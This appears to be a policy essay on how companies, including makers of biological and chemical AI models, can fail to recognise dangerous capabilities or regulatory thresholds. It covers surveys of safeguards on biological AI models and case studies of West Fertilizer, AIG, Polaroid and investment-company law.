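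The company's own changes were more modest. Urbina said he would discuss misuse in all his future papers. The company said it would restrict access to any models it offered to outsiders, and Ekins suggested that such a service could be set up to propose only molecules with low predicted toxicity. His later recommendations to other companies include training scientists to recognise potential misuse, keeping a person involved in the software's decisions, and asking whether a project should go ahead before it starts. There seems to be no public account of the company routinely reviewing each new model for potential misuse, so it is hard to tell whether the changes would last if Urbina and Ekins left.

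Ekins came to doubt whether the exercise had been wise. In the slides he credits publication with drawing more people into the discussion, then asks, "should it have even happened?" The company had already recognised the danger in conversation before anyone ran the program. Running it overnight added evidence and, above all, publicity, since an argument alone would probably not have brought a call from the White House. It also created new dangerous information. Another company that wants to know whether its scientific software could be misused can get most of the benefit from a similar conversation, and should get expert advice before going further.

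### Designing a molecule and making one

Several experts questioned how much the result mattered in practice. Lisa Jarvis wrote in The Japan Times' *Confronting AI's potential to create new chemical weapons* (2022) that a computer "merely churns out ideas" and somebody still has to make and test each molecule. She added that AI had not yet proved good at inventing medicines, so it was unlikely to be good at inventing weapons. She quoted the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who doubted that anyone who wants to cause havoc needs a new compound when old ones exist. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes on scientific ethics, told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are already so toxic that a more toxic one may make no real difference.

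Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected in Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it would make a weapon easier to develop. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) reports that Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, speaking at the OPCW workshop, called the concern obvious but warned against exaggerating it, because a model's predictions are only predictions and may be unreliable for molecules unlike those it learned from.

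Urbina said that some of the predictions would be wrong, but thought there was a real possibility that others were right. The article had already addressed how the molecules might be made, noting that many companies synthesise chemicals to order with few checks on what customers ask for. Ekins said the team did not want to portray the software as bad and regarded the article as a first step.

The point about synthesis shows that one obstacle may be lower than it looks, but it does not address Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence about everything that can go wrong between a promising design and a working weapon. The critics' reassuring view of the practical danger in 2022 was probably better supported. But the company had no view of the danger before the invitation, and it would have been equally unaware if its software had been much more dangerous.

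### Whether the field now looks unprompted

Sam Weiss Evans objected in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a spring 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the discovery had depended on luck. The developers, he wrote, "just happen to be invited" to a security conference after they had built their product. "Dual use" describes research that can serve both good and harmful ends. Scientists are neither trained nor rewarded for asking how their work could be misused, and American oversight focused mostly on lists of known pathogens. Evans concluded that new dangers were most likely to appear where nobody was looking.

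As an alternative, he described iGEM, a yearly student competition in synthetic biology that trains about 6,000 people to consider a project's social effects while they design it. Avin gave a similar example from business, a British programme for AI start-ups where every company must say in its first weeks how somebody might misuse its technology.

In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov surveyed more than 360 biological AI models for Epoch AI and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards, such as filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals or limits on access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

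Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, some as recently as early 2026. Of these, 3.2% have a documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards are general-purpose frontier models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the new count includes, so the slight improvement may only be apparent. The approximate numbers in this table are calculated from Epoch's percentages.

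| | Frontier language models | All other models |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the database | 22 | 1,174 |
| With a documented safeguard | 21 | 17 |
| With a risk assessment before release | 18 | 12 |
| With a test of dangerous abilities before release | 19 | 9 |

Outside the frontier language models, about one model in 70 has a safeguard and about one in 130 was tested for its capabilities. The two surveys cover models chosen in different ways, so comparing them cannot show a trend. But they contain no sign that the 2022 article changed what most developers do.

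The field is probably somewhat more careful than these numbers suggest. Many of the models could do little harm, and a developer may have considered the risk, found it negligible and written nothing about it. Epoch used AI to extract the information from papers and checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, so it could still have missed safeguards in other papers. The larger gap is in industry. Most models in the database come from universities, and Epoch has little insight into those that drug and biotechnology companies keep for themselves. A company like Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which built a commercial product, might not appear in the count today.

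"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) recommended offering models through an online service, where the developer can see and limit how people use them. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch's database are available solely in that way, while 23% have weights that anyone can download.

### Leaving dangerous data out

Some developers acted without a regulator's order. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, built Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model, and excluded certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from its training data. It also reported assessing the risks before release. EvolutionaryScale did something similar for the open version of ESM3, which designs proteins. Developers filtered data in this way for about six of the 17 specialised models with safeguards.

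The method suits a model that people can download, because users cannot simply switch it off as they might a filter on the model's answers. But Epoch warns that someone who has the weights could restore a missing ability by training the model further on the missing kind of data. The method also would not have helped Collaborations Pharmaceuticals much. A model of DNA can be very useful without data on dangerous viruses, but a drug company needs a model trained on toxicity data to keep poisonous compounds away from patients, so it has to control who uses the model and for what.

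A careful decision by one developer can affect many others. About a fifth of the models in Epoch's database build on an existing one, and 58 build on a single family, ESM-2, which researchers at Meta developed. But if the developer of a popular base model never considers misuse, that oversight may carry over into dozens of other teams' models.

### Why the rules for general-purpose models miss them

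The EU and Californian definitions described earlier require a model to have broad capabilities, but a scientific model can be dangerous because it is very good at one thing. A program that outputs molecules or protein sequences doesn't generate ordinary language, images or video, so it doesn't meet the European Commission's usual criterion for a general-purpose model. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but only if they are general-purpose.

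The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk also excludes them. Where Epoch could find estimates, training took between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP, so even the largest runs used about a tenth of the threshold. A model with Evo 2's 40 billion parameters would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach it. Epoch thinks that progress in biology depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, which makes compute an even worse guide to danger here than for language models.

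A 2023 US presidential order, since rescinded, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025). This threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general one. It would have covered the largest models in Epoch's database and missed nearly all the rest. It would also have missed Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which worked with drug-like molecules and ran its test on an old desktop computer. The EU's AI Act mentions biological risks, but as risks that general-purpose models may pose.

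There are reasons not to regulate most scientific models. Duties written for companies with billions in revenue would overwhelm a university group, and most protein models have nothing to do with weapons. A narrower rule could start from a model's data or purpose. Epoch already separates models that predict the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or resists drugs, and they are a small share of the total. METR's template for general-purpose developers already has a condition of this type, for training on chemical or biological data, which an engineer can check without imagining how an attacker might use the model.

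Regulators who wanted to write such a rule would have little evidence. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, argues that researchers now measure how much general-purpose models help novices with biological work, but lack basic measurements of what specialised models can do and how quickly that is changing. RAND Europe, a research institute, is developing an observatory to track the specialised models' risks.

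General-purpose agents can already choose suitable biological tools and carry out some of the first steps in operating them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Agents can also explain the results to people who could not interpret them alone. In 2022, a drug discovery company might reasonably have assumed that only trained chemists could use its software. It needs to recheck that assumption each time a stronger agent comes out.

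## Companies outside AI that missed what they had become

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals found out what its software could do because an outsider asked. Companies in other industries have crossed legal thresholds or moved into riskier business without being asked about it. Investigators and researchers have since worked out who knew what at several of these companies.

### West Fertilizer and the form it never filed

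The West Fertilizer Company sold fertilizer, seed, pesticides and fencing to farmers around West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. On 17 April 2013 its fertilizer building caught fire. The building held ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer that does not burn by itself but can explode when heated in a confined space. About 20 minutes after the first reports of the fire, some 30 tons of it exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injuring more than 260, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

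Since 2007 the Department of Homeland Security had required sites with more than a set amount of certain chemicals to report them in an online form called a Top-Screen. The department used the forms to identify high-risk sites, which then had to write security plans and accept inspections. The threshold for the kind of ammonium nitrate West sold was 2,000 pounds. West had up to 120,000 pounds but never filed the form, and the department did not know West had any until the explosion.

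The department had no other dependable way to find such sites. The official in charge of the programme told Congress that the department "must be able to count on facilities" to report (Wulf (2013), in *Statement for the Record*). From 2008 his staff had looked for companies that had not filed. They compared records with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), worked with officials in New York and New Jersey, and opened an anonymous tip line, but they found only a few companies and dropped several of these efforts because they took too much work.

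A company could learn of the rule from the Federal Register, the government's daily bulletin. Representative Bennie Thompson, who had drafted the original legislation, said that large firms have departments to follow the bulletin and that trade associations alert their members, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *West Fertilizer, Off the Grid* (2014). He worried about small firms that had no such department and belonged to no association. West did not belong to the national association of farm suppliers. It had been in business since 1962, so it could come under the 2007 rule without doing anything new.

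The Chemical Safety Board concluded that West had to submit the form, but even an owner who had read the rule might have doubted that it applied. Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that the 2,000-pound threshold covered only ammonium nitrate in transportable containers, and West kept its stockpile loose in wooden bins.

Other organisations knew much more about the site than Homeland Security did:

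| Who | What they knew | Why they did not act on the ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | West stored a large amount of ammonia, another fertilizer | ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list for risk plans |
| County emergency committee, state health department and local fire department | West reported its ammonia every year, and its ammonium nitrate in the form for 2012 | the county thought an exemption for fertilizer retailers applied |
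| Federal workplace safety agency (OSHA) | it had inspected the site in 1985 | the Board found no later inspection before the explosion |
| An earlier insurer | West had not dealt with safety problems the insurer had found | its surveys did not cover the explosion hazard |

Retailer exemptions kept West outside two sets of rules. The county committee relied on an exemption for fertilizer that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer. The Board found that this was a mistake, partly because West also blended fertilizers, and the exemption does not cover chemicals kept for blending. OSHA's rules on hazardous processes also exempted West as a retailer, because it earned more than half its income from sales to end users. Those rules would otherwise have required West to analyse the dangers of its ammonia tanks, which might have drawn attention to the ammonium nitrate nearby. OSHA dropped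 the income test in 2015, and the fertilizer industry estimated that more than 3,800 sites would lose their exemption.

A different OSHA rule did cover the storage of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, but its title was "Explosives and Blasting Agents". The Board warned that readers might think the rule covered only the explosives industry. The fertilizer industry's main trade association had made that mistake in the 1990s, when it told the EPA that the rule did not apply unless a site also handled explosives. Safety consultants who visited West did not mention the rule in their reports.

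Some of West's employees did not know that the fertilizer could explode. Many of those who did knew it only from the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. They generally knew they had to check that buyers of ammonium nitrate had registered, so they had learned to think about what a customer might do with it, but much less about the danger of their own stock.

The owners usually fixed problems when somebody told them. After the EPA cited West for failing to renew its risk plan for ammonia, the company had a new one written. After the state cited it for lacking an air permit, it set up maintenance and inspection programmes. So a letter from Homeland Security would plausibly have led West to file the missing form, as one did after the explosion. It is less certain that the form would have prevented the disaster. Homeland Security's programme was meant to stop terrorists, and the Board says only that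 an inspector might have noticed how West stored the fertilizer and prompted a change.

The law also relies on AI developers to recognise that it applies to them, although cloud providers, chip suppliers and testers each hold part of the evidence. Meituan and Nvidia are less likely than West to overlook a rule, since firms that can fund a training run of 10^25 FLOP can afford lawyers to read the EU's official journal. They could more easily repeat the other mistake and assume that their line of business exempts them. A manager at a delivery company might also skip a law about "frontier" AI, as fertilizer dealers skipped a rule about explosives.

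However, the threshold was more informative for West than a compute threshold is for an AI company. Ammonium nitrate has the same properties wherever it is stored, and accidents dating back to at least 1921 had shown how destructive it could be. The owners only had to weigh their stock and look up a number. A company that has added up its FLOP correctly still has to find out what its model can do.

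### AIG: a bill for terms the top managers had not known

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, with more than 100,000 employees. One unit of a few hundred people, AIG Financial Products, sold guarantees on securities made from mortgages. Under these contracts, known as credit default swaps, a bank paid AIG a regular fee, and AIG promised to cover the bank's losses if the securities failed.

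Many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the market value of the securities fell, or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. Suppose AIG had guaranteed $100 million of securities and their price fell by 15%. It might have had to deposit close to $15 million, even if every homeowner was still paying the mortgage. AIG could therefore run out of cash without ever having to pay a claim on the guarantees.

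The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of $79 billion in contracts of this kind. In early 2006 the unit had stopped selling new guarantees on securities backed by subprime mortgages, but it kept the ones it had already sold. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs asked for $1.8 billion in collateral. Several of AIG's top executives, including its chief executive, Martin Sullivan, told the Commission that they learned of the collateral terms only when such demands began to arrive.

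Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, did know the terms. He told the Inquiry Commission in 2010 that his staff had thoroughly reviewed the securities and that "I did not expect actual, economic losses on the portfolio", according to PropertyCasualty360 (2010). The unit's model estimated how likely the securities were to default but did not track their market price, which determined how much collateral AIG owed. Cassano might therefore have been right about defaults and still missed the danger to the company.

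The legal status of the contracts also kept them out of view. They resembled insurance, but deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from supervising them. AIG's federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks that the Inquiry Commission considered weak. If regulators had treated the contracts as insurance, AIG would have had to keep capital in reserve and could not have agreed to post collateral, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011).

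More than a year passed between Goldman's first demand and the rescue. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed six concerns about AIG in August 2008. They included the collateral AIG had already posted and the further demands that would follow a downgrade. The first was losses on investments from a separate activity, securities lending, so the guarantees were not AIG's only problem. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they became "acutely aware" of the company's condition only in September, the month the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

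A company like Meituan could easily have the same gap between a specialist team and its board. In AI, a close equivalent to Cassano's model is a test of how often a system refuses dangerous requests. Such a test can give excellent results without measuring what the system could do.

But AIG's managers did eventually get a demand for payment from Goldman. Goldman had its own money at stake, so it valued the securities and compared its figure with the contract. An AI developer has no counterparty like that. If a downloaded model helps someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears the loss and may never learn which model the attacker used. Testers such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis check models from outside, but they cannot demand anything from the developer.

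### Polaroid and the study of company identity

Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, had the skills for digital photography early, and its managers knew it. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how the company responded to digital photography, using company documents and interviews with current and former employees.

By 1989 Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging. In 1992 it had a prototype digital camera with a much sharper picture than most competitors offered. It did not sell a digital camera until 1996, when more than 40 other companies were already selling them, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

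Tripsas and Gavetti trace both Polaroid's skill in digital imaging and its delay in selling digital products to senior managers' beliefs. The managers thought Polaroid should pursue ambitious inventions over many years, so they paid for digital research long before it could earn anything. They also believed that the company made its money on film and that cameras existed to sell film, which digital cameras don't use. When staff proposed digital products with a profit margin of about 38%, senior managers saw little reason to prefer them to film, which earned about 70%.

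Polaroid's managers predicted digital imaging but misjudged what it meant for their company. In 1991 Polaroid gave its shareholders a sheet describing how businesses would turn images into digital files, with a picture of a Polaroid print going into a scanner. *Polaroid into digital*, an academic essay on snapshot photography, calls the sheet "a melancholy document" because the company foresaw the digital future but not that it would make the Polaroid print obsolete.

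Mary Tripsas later studied company identity more directly in *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of “The Digital Photography Company”* (2009). She defines identity as what insiders and outsiders see as core to an organisation. This identity creates expectations about what the company should do, and she calls a technology "identity-challenging" if it conflicts with those expectations.

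Tripsas followed a firm she called Linco, which made memory cards for digital cameras and described itself as "the digital photography company". The same kind of memory chip could go into a USB drive for carrying any sort of file, but USB drives were not photography, and Linco was slow to see the opportunity. Tripsas found two reasons why companies struggle to exploit technologies that don't fit their identity. Staff notice and interpret events in ways that fit the identity, so they may miss the technology altogether. And once managers do decide to change the identity, they find it built into the company's routines and into what customers and investors expect.

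If Tripsas's first finding is right, staff at companies that do not see themselves as AI developers may miss signs of risk in evidence they have collected themselves, because they read it only as news about the product. The second finding suggests that an announcement from the chief executive will not be enough, since Meituan could call itself a frontier developer and still have no team, budget or reporting line for severe risks.

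Each of the two studies concerns a single company, so they can show how beliefs may steer attention but not how often they do. Polaroid also mostly harmed itself, by holding back a useful technology. The AI companies described so far have released their models quickly, and the danger is that a capability reaches millions of people before the company has thought about it.

A company's identity does not always keep it from recognizing what it has become. Cursor, for example, wanted customers to see it as an AI laboratory. But a company can take on an identity for its prestige without accepting the duties that go with it.

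### The accidental investment company

Under American securities law, a company can become an investment company, like a mutual fund, without buying or selling anything. The Investment Company Act of 1940 can classify a firm this way once "investment securities", such as shares in other firms, make up more than 40% of its assets, excluding cash and government bonds.

Suppose a software company has $700 million in offices, patents and other business assets, and a $300 million stake in a start-up. The stake makes up 30% of its assets. If the stake doubles in value, it makes up 46% (600 / 1,300), and the company may now legally be an investment company, even though its staff are doing the same work as before. The same can happen when a company sells a division and invests the proceeds, or when a young drug company raises money years before it can spend it.

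The consequences are serious. Investment companies face strict limits on borrowing and on dealings with their own managers. One that should have registered and did not may be unable to enforce its contracts. It would make little sense to impose all this on a software company because of a good year in the stock market, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote Rule 3a-2 for what it calls "transient" investment companies. The rule gives a firm up to one year to get back to its ordinary business, on these conditions:

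- it must genuinely intend to return to another business as soon as reasonably possible
- its actions must show that intention
- its board must record the intention in a resolution
- it may use the rule only once in three years

The third condition is the most useful for understanding how companies notice what they have become. A board must learn that the company has crossed the threshold before it can pass the resolution, and the minutes then show what the directors knew and when.

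National Presto Industries, a Wisconsin company best known for its pressure cookers, stayed above the 40% line for too long to use the rule. It had built up a large holding of securities over many years while it looked for businesses to buy. In 2002 the SEC sued it for operating as an unregistered investment company, and in 2005 a trial court agreed. Presto won on appeal in 2007. In *SEC v. National Presto Industries*, the appeals court accepted that securities made up more than 40% of the company's assets, but held that its main business was still making and selling goods. The judges gave great weight to how investors would see the company, reasoning that they would buy its shares for the appliances and other products, not as a substitute for a fund.

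How Presto presented itself therefore helped its case, whereas the EU's General Court did not count being mainly a retailer in Zalando's favor. The difference makes sense because the American law protects investors, who rely on what a company tells them about its business. People who might be harmed by a cyberattack do not rely on the annual report of the company that made the model. Under the AI Act, too, a company would have to base its argument on its model's abilities, not on its reputation as a delivery service.

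The 40% test resembles the definitions of "frontier" that compare a model with its rivals. If every leading lab withdrew its best model, a model that had been fourteen months behind could be within twelve. A company near the threshold would have to repeat the comparison regularly, as finance departments do with the 40% ratio when they prepare their accounts.

A one-year grace period would be harder to justify for AI. A company with too many securities can sell some to lower the ratio, but an AI developer cannot undo a training run or recall published weights. Extra time for paperwork does little harm if the company withholds the model until it has finished testing, but would be dangerous if the company released the model in the meantime.

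### Companies that noticed in time

West, AIG and Polaroid are famous because they ended badly, so their cases can show how a company misses what it has become, but not how often this happens. If 1,000 companies cross a threshold and 990 notice, the ten that do not will produce nearly all the disasters and official reports. Someone who reads only those reports will conclude that companies hardly ever notice.

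Such stories also become simpler as people repeat them. *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that Giovanni Gavetti told a meeting of health-care chief executives that their position reminded him of Polaroid's and Kodak's in the 1990s. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) describes half a century in which Kodak explored digital technology and still failed, although Kodak is the standard example of a company that failed because it underestimated a new technology. If that account is right, Kodak noticed early and its difficulty was what to do next, which is a different problem from West's.

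The chemical reports are rare evidence of companies that did notice. By July 2013 Homeland Security had received more than 44,000 of the forms that West never filed. It had initially marked more than 8,500 sites as high-risk, and Wulf reported that more than 3,000 had removed, reduced or changed their chemical stocks. Some may have done so mainly to escape regulation. Even so, tens of thousands of businesses, many of which would not have considered themselves security risks, had checked their stock against a government list and reported it.

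The number of sites that should have reported is much less certain. At the hearing after the explosion, the subcommittee's chairman said that "literally thousands" of sites had escaped the department's notice, and Thompson thought it might be tens of thousands. Assuming each form came from a different site that had to file, the department had heard from about 92% of those sites if 4,000 were missing and 52% if 40,000 were.

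GAO compared agencies' lists to look for companies that had failed to report. In Texas it found 189 sites that had reported ammonium nitrate to at least one of three agencies. Only 52 had reported to Homeland Security, and only 17 appeared on all three lists. GAO could not tell how many of the 137 sites missing from Homeland Security's list should have been on it, because each agency had its own thresholds and exemptions. Better figures may never be available. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, and the agency that ran it announced that it could no longer require companies to file, according to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*.

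AI regulators would face the same difficulty. They could compare cloud bills, chip sales and published model cards with the notices they had received, and use any mismatch to decide which companies to question. But they could not conclude from a mismatch alone that a company had broken the law, because it might have rented chips for a model that only ranks videos, or stayed just under the threshold.

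Yahoo dealt in time with the question of whether it had become an investment company. One of the largest internet companies of the 1990s, it held a great deal of money in securities. In 2000 it asked the SEC for an order declaring that its main business was something other than investing, and the SEC granted it that June. The law encourages such requests by giving companies that apply in good faith a 60-day exemption while the SEC considers the case.

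In 2017 Yahoo sold its websites and email service to Verizon, which left it mainly with large shareholdings in Alibaba and Yahoo Japan. This time it registered as an investment company without contesting the classification, and changed its name to Altaba.

Yahoo had advantages that an AI developer may lack. The ratio came from accounts it had to prepare anyway, its lawyers knew the 40% rule, and ignoring the rule could have made its contracts unenforceable. Yahoo could also ask for a decision on its status before anything had gone wrong. A company can contest its model's classification under the AI Act in a similar way, but it first has to produce a compute total and test results, which ordinary accounting does not require.
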